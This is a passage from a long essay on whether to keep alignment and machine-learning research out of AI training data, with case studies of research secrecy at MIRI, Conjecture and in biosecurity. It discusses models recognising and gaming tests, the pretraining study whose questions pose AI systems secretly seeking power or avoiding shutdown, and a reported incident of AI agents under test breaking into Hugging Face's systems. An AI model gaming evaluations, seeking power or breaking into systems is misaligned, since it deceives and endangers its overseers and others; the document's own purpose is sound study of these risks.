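A model learns about AI research mainly from papers, textbooks and code, which far outnumber forum posts. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* therefore proposes that developers leave out machine-learning papers as well as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The post argues that this could make AI much safer with almost no loss of general abilities. That may be true, but a company that wants its models to help build the next ones would lose an ability it needs. Removing only the forums would affect that ability less, but would also do less for safety. A post with an unusual capabilities idea is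 probably more dangerous when an AI agent finds it by searching than when a model is trained on it, since models usually retain little of a page that appears once in their training data.

Descriptions of tests are different, because one accurate description may be enough for a model to recognise the test. The model may then behave better during the test than in ordinary use, which would lead its developers to trust it too much. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes that developers remove documents about their methods for detecting and stopping misaligned AI, and about how the model itself works. Even developers who care only about their own products have a good reason to do this, because they need reliable test results.

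Hobbhahn and Chan advise keeping a few tests for deception private. This protects the tests better than a filter does, because an unpublished test leaves no copies to find. But outside researchers cannot check an unpublished test. An author can often publish a test's results and the kind of behaviour it measured, and share the exact questions only with people who want to repeat it.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

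A model learns to continue text the way similar text usually continues. If most of the AI systems described in its training data deceive their makers, the model may behave the same way when a prompt says that it is an AI. This would be self-fulfilling misalignment, in which predictions of misbehaving AI help produce it.

DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that existing evidence suggested text about misaligned AI may make models misaligned. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale. If the results were positive, he wanted a leading laboratory to try the best remedies on a large scale. A commenter suggested training a small model further on pessimistic essays and stories about AI. The reply was that researchers already had similar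 evidence, and that it would be better to mix such text into the model's original training data.

Some critics blame safety researchers directly. The first chatbots had almost no examples of helpful AI assistants to learn from, so on this view, later models filled in the character from whatever people had since written about AI, including many predictions that it would turn on humans. One of Turner's readers worried that people would use his argument as an easy way to dismiss anyone who warned about AI. Turner's own claims were more cautious. The Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the effect still "pretty hypothetical".

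### The pretraining experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of experiment that Turner's reader was told would be better. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. Pretraining, the initial stage of training, used about 550 billion tokens of text for each model.

The first of the four models was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of words and names to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The list flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of documents that the researchers had generated with other AI systems. One set of documents showed AI systems behaving badly when the stakes were high, and the other showed them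 behaving well when they faced similar choices. The documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots, and made up about 1% of the training data for each of these two models.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and similar sources, and wrote the extra documents to match those situations. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote none to match them, to see whether any effect would spread to new situations.

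The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories of misaligned AI raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. Stories of aligned AI lowered the rate to 9%. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the rise to 51% might mean only that the model had lost a weak preference for the better answer. The fall to 9% is harder to dismiss, especially because the model did equally well on situations it had not read about.

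All four models then went through the same post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It included about two million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model whose earlier training used only ordinary text.

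The model trained on stories of misaligned AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train that behaviour out of a model. However, when they added such stories only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training. Adding aligned stories only in an extra stage at the very end, with about a tenth as much such text, gave a final rate of 15.2%, nearly as good as the 13.2% from adding them throughout.

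### How much this should worry authors

The experiment supports Turner's general claim that training text about AI affects how models behave, but it gives forum authors much less reason to stop writing. The stories of misaligned AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, with an average of 2,780 documents for each matching question. The Alignment Forum held two thousand posts in 2021. If they averaged 3,000 tokens each, the whole forum contained about six million tokens, and the model was trained on roughly 900 times as much text about misalignment. Even this much text had only a small effect, and none on the textbook questions.

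Removing discussion of AI from the ordinary text had a larger effect, but that discussion included news, fiction and advertising as well as safety research, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from removing the research. It also does not separate the effect of removing pessimistic writing about AI from the effect of removing other writing about AI, since the filter removed most of both.

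A commenter on Turner's essay thought self-censorship could not make a noticeable difference among trillions of tokens. A post of 3,000 tokens makes up three ten-billionths of a training set of ten trillion. People who write about possible futures for AI have made a similar argument. They added that models are already trained on thousands of stories about good and bad AI, and that one more matters far less than getting human readers to think about the danger. They thought that if the effect on models turned out to be serious, AI companies should clean their data, since nobody could organise the whole world to stop discussing alignment.

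An essay may influence a model more than its share of the training data suggests if developers favour long, carefully written text late in training, when Tice and colleagues found larger effects. They also leave open whether a fixed number of documents could influence a model regardless of how much other text it is trained on. If so, the other text would protect models less than the commenter assumed.

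The results may not carry over to the leading AI systems. The four models were far smaller and weaker, and the researchers could afford to train only one of each. They measured which action a model chose in a single multiple-choice question, not what it would do over days of work with access to tools. Their post-training was also much simpler than leading laboratories', and its safety examples dealt mostly with people misusing AI, not with AI seeking power. More thorough post-training might erase the difference. But Tice and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that pretraining has a more persistent influence on larger models. Nobody has yet shown which effect matters more at full scale.

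Training a well-behaved model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave much more broadly, and the researchers found that aligned stories did not prevent this. Models trained on those stories scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability. Still, if positive examples work at full scale, developers can add them without asking authors to withhold posts.

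### Ways to keep a post out

Authors, forums and developers can all try to keep a post away from AI systems, but none of them can do it alone.

| Method | Who has to cooperate | How the text still gets through | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Developers | Quotations, summaries and copies without the string | Any author can add one, but outsiders cannot tell which laboratories respect it |
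| Crawler rules | The forum and whoever runs the crawler | Mirrors, old copies and crawlers that ignore the rules | Each forum's rules are public and can change at any time |
| Login wall | The forum and its users | New accounts and copies made by members | Anyone can read the three forums without an account |
| Filtering by developers | Laboratories | Indirect discussion that the filter misses | Laboratories disclose little about their filters |

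A canary string keeps a post out of training data only if developers search their data for the string and discard the pages that contain it. Authors can also use the string to detect failed filtering, since a model that can complete it was probably trained on text containing it. LessWrong users have pointed out that publicly available models often respond that they don't recognise canary strings. Such a response is weak evidence that a page was excluded, because the model may have been trained on the page without memorising the string.

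When LessWrong users discussed a plan to protect selected posts with canary strings, one feared that laboratories basically ignored the strings and that authors would share more because they felt protected. Suppose a string reduces the chance that a post enters training data by 20%, but authors who rely on it publish twice as many sensitive posts. With these invented numbers, 60% more sensitive posts would enter the data. The plan's proposer replied that authors should use the string only on posts they would have published anyway. That is the right rule, but it depends on authors being honest with themselves. A string can also become an attention hazard, because anyone can search for it to find posts that worried their authors.

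A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers, the programs that visit websites and copy their pages, should stay away. These rules apply to the whole site. *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* found that none of the robots.txt files on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum excluded the crawlers that collect text for language models. A participant in the discussion accepted that no such rule could protect real secrets, but thought it still worth having for people who would prefer that models did not train on their writing. A simple rule gives imperfect protection but is easy to set up, so a site can cover far more text with it than with a complicated system.

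A forum that wants to exclude AI developers has to block the right crawlers. *Keeping content out of AI training datasets* explains that Meta trained its first LLaMA model partly on datasets derived from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Blocking Meta's own crawler would not have kept a forum out of that data. The digital-rights group EFF noted in December 2023 that blocking Common Crawl also removes a site from many uses unrelated to AI. Google's AI products share a crawler identity with its search engine, so a forum that blocked that crawler would lose its place in search results, where many newcomers find it.

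Crawler rules are requests, which a crawler can ignore. Liu, Luo and colleagues describe stronger measures, such as services that stand between a site and its visitors and block unwanted crawlers, but note that few measures are designed to stop a determined, well-resourced scraper. UNESCO and several open-source software projects use software that screens out bots. GNOME, one of these projects, reportedly halved the number of server processes behind its code site after installing it. This suggests that the software stopped a lot of automated traffic, but not that it would stop a determined AI company.

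Copies on other sites weaken any method that protects a post on only one. Turner's essay about dangerous training data is on his own website, and at least part of it is also on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, an alternative LessWrong reader. All four sites would have to keep crawlers away, and he could do nothing about a newsletter that quoted him. The person who proposed protecting selected posts acknowledged this problem but thought enough writing exists only on LessWrong to make the effort worthwhile. Removing one copy may also help even if others remain, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data.

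A login wall would stop ordinary crawlers, including those that ignore robots.txt, and would make posts harder for AI agents to find by searching. But members could still paste posts into a chatbot, and new human readers would have much more trouble finding the forums.

Filtering by developers is the only method that can catch every copy of a post, because developers can inspect the text they have collected. *On excluding dangerous information from training* argues that developers could easily train a small model to recognise and discard documents on a narrow dangerous subject, such as parts of cybersecurity. Its argument does not extend to AI safety, a broader subject that overlaps with philosophy, fiction and ordinary computer science. A researcher in a separate forum discussion expected such a filter to miss perhaps 1% or 0.1% of alignment writing, because some of it is indirect or allegorical.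 Missing one document in a thousand might not matter for general predictions about AI, but it could if that document described a test in detail.

Developers could also label text instead of removing it. They would train a model on examples of good and bad behaviour marked as such, then prompt it only for the good kind. This takes about as much work as filtering, since someone still has to sort the documents, but it lets the model learn what can go wrong.

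### The case for leaving posts in

An AI system helping with safety research would repeat old mistakes and miss well-known objections if it had never read any alignment research. The commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that such text would help models do alignment research, and someone replied that this benefits only models used for that work. Few models were used that way in 2022, but the benefit matters more now that laboratories give AI agents part of their research work.

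A researcher who appears to belong to Tice's team said on a forum that they did not expect to recommend filtering discussion of AI out of pretraining data. Filtering would leave models badly informed about AI, which could make them worse at alignment research and at advising governments and the public about AI's risks. Adding examples of good AI behavior had also worked better than filtering. Many of those examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen few AI systems face such a choice. A critic of filtering compared a model that reads only harmless text to a rabbit that cannot protect itself from predators.

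One EA Forum writer suggested supplementing models' training data with the edit histories of researchers' Google Docs, recordings of their screens, and their conversations with one another, because a finished paper shows little of the thinking behind it. Such data might well teach a model how good researchers work, but it would also contain ideas that authors had cut from their drafts and the private documents that closed groups try to protect.

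Developers can avoid part of this conflict by giving a model sensitive material only when it needs it. They could leave descriptions of current tests out of its training data, then show it the description of a particular test when they ask it to improve that test under supervision. The model might understand the material less well than if it had trained on it, and the developers would have to stop it from finding the other descriptions by searching. But they would know which tests it had seen and could judge it on the others.

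## Whether secrecy has hindered outside scrutiny

People who withhold an idea from AI developers usually withhold it from critics too. Critics are then unable to check the idea for mistakes, and the people who withheld it may rely on any mistakes for years.

### What an outsider needs

Suppose a safety group announces that nobody knows how to stop AI booking programs from overspending, so companies should stop selling them. To check this, an outsider needs the group's premises, such as what it counts as overspending, and its evidence, such as the tests it ran. The outsider also needs a record of its failed attempts, because the claim that nobody knows how is weak if the group tried only two fixes.

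The premises of the main arguments about AI risk have been in print for years. The evidence is sometimes missing, as when forecasters cite private reasons for the dates they predict. Failed attempts are the hardest to learn about, because researchers in most fields seldom publish their failures, and a secrecy policy gives them another reason not to.

AI companies also keep secrets to stop rivals from copying them. When outsiders can't check a company's claim that its model is safe, this commercial secrecy is usually the reason, and looser forum norms would not help. MIRI is a better test of whether the norms hinder scrutiny because it is a non-profit and had no product to protect.

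### MIRI stops publishing by default

Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update: our new research directions*, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The research aimed at what he called "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. As a child, he was confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700, but students can now learn the clearer concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI wanted to work out similarly clear concepts for ideas such as "optimisation" and "alignment".

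Soares gave several reasons for secrecy, only one of which was that the results might be dangerous. He couldn't predict whether a clearer theory of alignment would also help people build AI. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but does not make computers faster, in which case he thought MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. But it might resemble probability theory, which was central to the development of programs that recognise cats in photographs, though it cannot do this by itself. Working out where an insight leads can take years, so he wanted long delays before release.

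Soares's other reasons were about getting research done. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared. Writing for outsiders also took time. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their ideas into a few equations.

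The comparison with Faraday weakens the argument that publishing would be dangerous, since notes too muddled to help other alignment researchers are unlikely to help a developer either. The two arguments are consistent only if the danger comes later, after somebody has developed the ideas further. In that case, MIRI could have published early notes on dead ends at little risk, though writing them up would have taken time.

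MIRI withheld the technical details of several new projects. It was looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, and for parts of thinking that a program could do in a way people can follow. It was also building software to test its ideas about alignment. Soares had solved the original version of one of MIRI's published problems and promised a paper on it "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Some of MIRI's other research remained public.

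Soares said he was trying to convey his beliefs about the policy, not to give an argument that would persuade any rational person, so outsiders could not fully check the case for secrecy. He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists, more trouble recruiting, and donors who could not tell whether the work deserved support. MIRI accepted these drawbacks partly because it was less short of money than before.

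Forum users hardly argued about the decision at first. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger 2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement, drew 12 comments, and the highest-rated one began with the difficulty of concentrating in the age of the internet. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 a great year in which research "continued apace". MIRI had gained three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and was talking to many promising candidates, so the policy had evidently not stopped recruitment. However, donors had only MIRI's own account of how the research was going.

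### How donors judged work they couldn't see

A forum user called Larks reviewed AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021, comparing what each produced with what it spent. Larks did not oppose secrecy in general and thought there was a strong case that openness about building AGI was bad. But in the 2019 review, Larks refused to recommend giving people money just because they said they were doing good things.

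Larks pointed out that an organisation with nothing to show might have failed to produce anything, might enjoy believing it had exciting secrets, or might be doing something bad. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested they at least believed in their work. But Larks noted that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on something pointless.

A donor can learn almost nothing from a secretive organisation's silence, so she has to rely on what she thought of it before it stopped publishing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that an organisation has made an important discovery this year. An open organisation with a discovery would publish nothing only 10% of the time, so if it publishes nothing, her estimate should fall to 9%. A secretive organisation with a discovery might publish nothing 90% of the time, so its silence should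 lower her estimate only to 47%.

A researcher funded by MIRI, probably Kosoy, agreed that donors could fairly judge organisations by their public output alone, but thought that a secrecy policy should not disqualify an organisation from funding. On this view, some of a donation would pay for work the donor never saw, just as some of it pays for management. This argument works well for an organisation that still publishes a lot, but less well for one whose main projects are secret, because its public work may reveal little about them.

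Another reader doubted that secrecy had prevented much scrutiny of MIRI. When MIRI was open about its research, most academics took no interest, and hardly anybody read or built on a set of formal papers it had prepared for a conference. A few people, such as Paul Christiano, did discuss the research, but mostly to say that they didn't see why it would work.

Donors benefit from knowing when a respected researcher can't see why a plan would work, but they can't learn this if the researcher never sees the plan. A single publication can also change a funder's mind. Forum users recalled that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had thought poorly of MIRI's work until MIRI published a paper on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy then made a substantial donation. If their memory is right, a result with no practical use persuaded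 a sceptical funder, and MIRI's new policy made such results less likely to appear.

The reader who defended MIRI still worried about the effect on public debate. The reader thought that people had noticed the good reasons for secrecy but that nobody was planning how the debate would continue once participants stopped saying what they believed.

### What became of the research

MIRI reported slower progress in 2019 than it had expected. Larks gave this little weight, because such reports mostly reflect how willing an organisation is to promote itself. The reader who defended MIRI thought a disappointing report at least did not look like an attempt to mislead. This seems right, since an organisation that wants donations has little reason to invent bad news. But donors could not tell from the report whether the problem was hard or MIRI's approach was poor.

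In 2024 MIRI announced a new strategy that put much more emphasis on policy and public outreach. According to a statement quoted by a forum user, Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past alignment research had failed. The user, an interested outsider, was surprised, having assumed that MIRI's research programme, the best known in the field, was still making progress in several directions.

Because MIRI's research failed, keeping it secret did not deprive other researchers of a solution, which makes the secrecy look less harmful. But they still lack a record of what MIRI tried. Someone who starts on a similar idea today may repeat years of work, and cannot tell whether MIRI abandoned it for a good reason.

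The missing record also limits what outsiders can learn about how hard alignment is. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is too hard to solve in time. She might expect a project like MIRI's to fail 95% of the time if that is true and 70% of the time if it is false, since most ambitious research fails anyway. News of the failure should raise her estimate only to 58%. If she could read the research and saw that each attempt had run into the same general obstacle, she might think this five times as likely if alignment is too hard as if it is not, which should raise her estimate from 50% to 83%. If she saw only ordinary mistakes, her estimate should hardly change.

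MIRI's researchers have seen the details of their secret work, so they can reasonably be more pessimistic than outsiders, but they cannot expect outsiders to share their confidence. However, much of the case for a change of strategy does not depend on that work. One supporter argued that AI was advancing too fast for alignment research to keep up, and anyone can check how fast AI is advancing.

### Secrecy between colleagues

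*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Jessica Taylor, 2021) describes limits on criticism among MIRI's own staff, which can help an organisation find its mistakes when it excludes outside critics. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and CFAR was a closely connected organisation that taught reasoning skills. Around 2017, she wrote, many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. Executives told researchers not to ask what others were doing, since someone with a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. If her account is accurate, MIRI was keeping secrets from its own staff at least a year before it announced its policy publicly.

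Keeping colleagues from reading each other's work weakens internal criticism. Suppose each researcher who reads a flawed proof has an independent 20% chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 89% if ten read the proof, but 36% if only two do.

People also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post that estimated when powerful AI would arrive, because they thought serious discussion of the question within the community would itself make AI arrive sooner. She doubted the short timelines that MIRI's leaders believed in, so the argument for silence protected their view from a well-placed critic. She later published similar forecasting work elsewhere and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. She also found it hard to complain about the restrictions, because explaining what was wrong with them meant discussing the subjects they covered.

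Her post was mainly about the psychological effects of this environment. She had a psychotic episode in October 2017, and thought it unsurprising that someone encouraged to believe a blog post could destroy the world might come to believe the same about her own thoughts. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that she had left out the influence of a circle of MIRI's critics, though he said he lacked hard evidence for all his points. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she reported that her first post fell from more than 200 points to 61 after his comment, which had 382. Readers evidently found his explanation of her illness persuasive, but it did not address whether executives had told researchers to stop asking about each other's work.

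In the replies, one commenter thought it made no sense for MIRI to keep secrets from its own researchers, since it had hired people who understood the danger and needed them to think as productively as possible. Another answered that armies, intelligence agencies and ordinary companies all limit information to those who need it. This commenter argued that even trustworthy people sometimes make mistakes, so an organisation should limit how much each of them can reveal.

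This is a good reason to restrict a dangerous detail, but MIRI was trying to make discoveries, and it often isn't obvious in advance who needs to know about a half-finished idea. One participant suggested that researchers might all trust one another while sharing less with support staff, so that the researchers, at least, could criticise each other's work. Someone else defended setting up the rules early, because an organisation that waits until it has a dangerous secret may act too late.

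Taylor describes the rules in specific terms, and I know of no reply that denies them, but this is one person's account of events four years earlier. Taylor compared MIRI to Leverage Research. A commenter who had talked to many people about Leverage thought it had been far more secretive than MIRI, but conceded that MIRI might have controlled information more tightly than the commenter had realised.

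### Conjecture and its anonymous critics

Conjecture published its infohazard policy partly to encourage accountability, writing "shame on us if we break this principle". In June 2023, two anonymous authors published a long critique of the company on the EA Forum. Most of it concerned Conjecture's public research, management and commercial plans, which the authors could assess without confidential information. But they could not assess Conjecture's new research programme, "cognitive emulation", which aimed to build AI systems that reason the way people do.

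Conjecture was withholding details of the programme under its policy. Other forum users had asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind it, and the critics said Conjecture had not answered them. The critics recommended that Conjecture publish more technical detail unless it had a specific hazard in mind, and in that case show the plan to a small group of trusted outside researchers.

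The critics also thought the policy gave too much power to Leahy, the only person who knew about every project. Staff who can't see much of a company's work can't easily judge whether its strategy is sound or whether it is adding to the danger from AI. The critics were not sure how serious this problem was, because they did not know how many secret projects Conjecture had.

Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and complained that it did not engage with the company's current direction. The critics replied that there was little public information about that direction. Conjecture can't reasonably blame outsiders for failing to discuss a plan it withholds, unless it gives somebody another way to see it.

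Conjecture said it had opened itself to outside scrutiny in August 2022, when it discussed its strategy in a private channel with about 15 people who advised on grants. It described this as a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone, and was willing to publish the conversation if the other participants agreed. But the critics dated the new programme to that November, so the advisers probably learned little about it from these discussions.

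The critics also withheld information. They remained anonymous and relied on sources who had asked for confidentiality for some of their most serious claims. Conjecture said it could not answer accusations without the details, and a commenter noted that readers couldn't use the critics' reputations to decide how far to trust them. Confidentiality protected the sources, but readers, like donors to MIRI, had to accept or reject claims without seeing the evidence.

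### How secrecy affects work on pandemics

People in the effective altruism movement who work on biological risks are stricter about sharing information than AI safety researchers, and one of them described the results in an EA Forum post. Senior people disagree about what counts as an infohazard and hesitate to explain their reasons, since an explanation could itself be hazardous, so newcomers learn to defer to them. One researcher quoted in the post said that junior people concentrate on a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light, and leave many other defences unexplored.

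Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade outsiders. For example, a stockpile of powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost about $8 billion a year. To justify this, an advocate has to show that a pandemic could be worse than an ordinary one and that respirators would work against it. That means describing the worse pathogen in detail that biosecurity researchers most want to keep private.

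An adviser quoted in the post said that advocates who could not give their reasons were already making other people suspicious. A professor sympathetic to the movement's aims could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss it.

The post contrasted this with the lively public debate about AI alignment. The main difference is that people in biosecurity often withhold a premise of their argument, namely how a disease could kill far more people than any before it. An AI safety researcher can explain why an AI might resist its makers without telling anyone how to build such an AI.

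A grantmaker who replied thought infohazards were only one cause of the field's secrecy. Her organisation also published little because writing takes time, donors value discretion, and some disclosures look bad. She considered these obstacles easier to remove. The same may be true in AI safety. Leahy and colleagues noted that researchers leave many harmless experiments unpublished only because nobody has written them up.

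The post proposed a cautious manual on what not to share, a trusted person newcomers could text with questions, and a private forum with moderators. The manual and the adviser would help newcomers most. The private forum would let insiders criticise one another but would not help the professor.

### Taylor's argument about conflict

Taylor also made a more general case against the way people use the word "infohazard". She started from a standard result in decision theory, which is that a rational person deciding alone never expects to be worse off for learning something. In the formula, *a* is an action, *u* is how good the result would be, and *m* is what the person might learn:

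average over m of [max over a of E(u | a, m)] ≥ max over a of E(u | a)

Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its new model is safe. Releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing an unsafe one is worth −50, and releasing nothing is worth 0. Without further information, the company should release the model, with an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it can first learn for certain whether the model is safe, it will release only a safe one, and the expected value rises to 9. A less reliable test would help less, but it could not lower the expected value below 4, because the company could always ignore the result.

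The result does not hold when people want different things. A poker player, for example, is worse off if her opponent sees her cards. Taylor judged that 21 of the 33 kinds of information hazard in Bostrom's catalogue involved, or might involve, an adversary or conflicting interests. The other 12 mostly involved human weaknesses, such as disappointment or distraction, that a perfectly rational person would not have.

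Taylor concluded that calling information an infohazard is evidence of a conflict that the speaker may be hiding. She gave the example of cult leaders who tell followers they are not yet ready for certain knowledge. The leaders say they are protecting the followers, but the followers lose the means to judge the leaders. She advised anyone who hears the word to ask who loses when the information stays hidden.

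One commenter wanted to define "infohazard" more narrowly than Bostrom does, which doesn't affect Taylor's main point. Another pointed out that people with the same goals can still harm one another if they have different beliefs. Taylor agreed that different beliefs have much the same effect as different goals.

Differences in belief matter in AI safety because many developers also want a good future and think their work is safe. Hiding a training method from these developers may prevent harm, but if the evidence that it is dangerous is also hidden, their belief goes uncorrected. If the disagreement is mainly about facts, safety researchers should be much more willing to publish their reasons for worry than their technical ideas.

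Taylor's suspicion of hidden conflict does not fit ordinary capabilities secrets very well, because the conflict is in the open. Kosoy, for example, said plainly that she wanted to withhold results from outside machine-learning researchers. The suspicion is more useful when secrets are kept from supposed allies. MIRI's donors and its own researchers shared its aims, but secrecy made it harder for them to notice if its leaders were wrong. Beren's warning that leaders can defend a bad decision by citing secret reasons concerns the same danger.

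### Whether the important arguments are public

The case for AI risk is public, which is the best reply to people who think secrecy has protected it from criticism. Soares credited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with making the arguments clear enough that a teenager could follow them, and people have disputed those arguments in print and on the forums ever since. The norms withhold mostly technical material, such as MIRI's software, and nobody needs that to question whether an advanced AI would seek power.

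The reply is less convincing for two narrower claims. The first is that powerful AI will arrive by a particular date. Forecasters sometimes leave out their best evidence for this, and people discouraged Taylor from publishing hers. The second is that researchers have already tried the promising approaches to alignment. Critics can't fully check either claim from public sources, and both affect what governments should do.

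Few named outsiders seem to have said that secrecy stopped them from checking an argument. Larks is a pseudonym, Conjecture's critics were anonymous, and the biosecurity post did not name its professor. Taylor gave her name but was an insider during the events. No prominent sceptic of AI risk appears to have made this complaint, probably because the public arguments give sceptics plenty to dispute. However, people rarely complain about research they don't know exists, so the lack of complaints is only weak evidence that secrecy did no harm.

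### How to check a secret claim

An author who withholds evidence can say so, and say whether the conclusion depends on it. Readers can then ignore any part of the argument they can't check. A group that asks a government to restrict AI should also make a case that stands on public evidence alone, because officials cannot defend a law by citing reasons they have never seen. Saying that a secret exists may draw attention to it, but the author can usually name the type of evidence, such as "an unpublished experiment", without naming the subject.

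Conjecture suggested that every AI organisation answer the same questionnaire about its plans and beliefs. This would help donors compare organisations and make it easy to see when one refused to answer a question, but it would not show whether the answers were true.

A third party can check some answers without publishing the secrets. Chan proposed this for examples of safety work that had helped developers, and Conjecture's critics proposed it for cognitive emulation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out a check of this kind by investigating the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and published its findings in August. Readers therefore didn't have to rely on OpenAI alone, though they did have to trust METR.

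A funder could arrange something similar for a secretive research group. Suppose the group has 20 private projects and half of them are worthless. If a reviewer picks five at random, the chance that all five are good is only 1.6%. The reviewer could report how many of the five had produced something worthwhile without revealing their content. The funder should choose the reviewer, since the group would be tempted to pick a friend. The reviewer must also be free to publish an unfavourable verdict.

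Publishing secret work late, rather than never, is another way to limit what critics lose. Soares accepted that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI, but the policy set no date for sharing them. He also acknowledged that a longer wait would give others less time to build on MIRI's work and make them more likely to repeat it. A group could instead review each secret project after two years and publish it unless somebody could still explain why that would be dangerous. It could begin with failed attempts, which would save other researchers time and usually help developers less than successes would.

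Forecasters can make a delayed disclosure more convincing by publishing a cryptographic hash of a written prediction when they make it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and finding a different document with the same hash is practically impossible. When a forecaster later releases the document, anyone can confirm that she wrote it before the hash appeared and has not changed it since. She could cheat by publishing hashes of many contradictory predictions and revealing only the one that came true, so she should number her predictions and promise to reveal them all by a fixed date.
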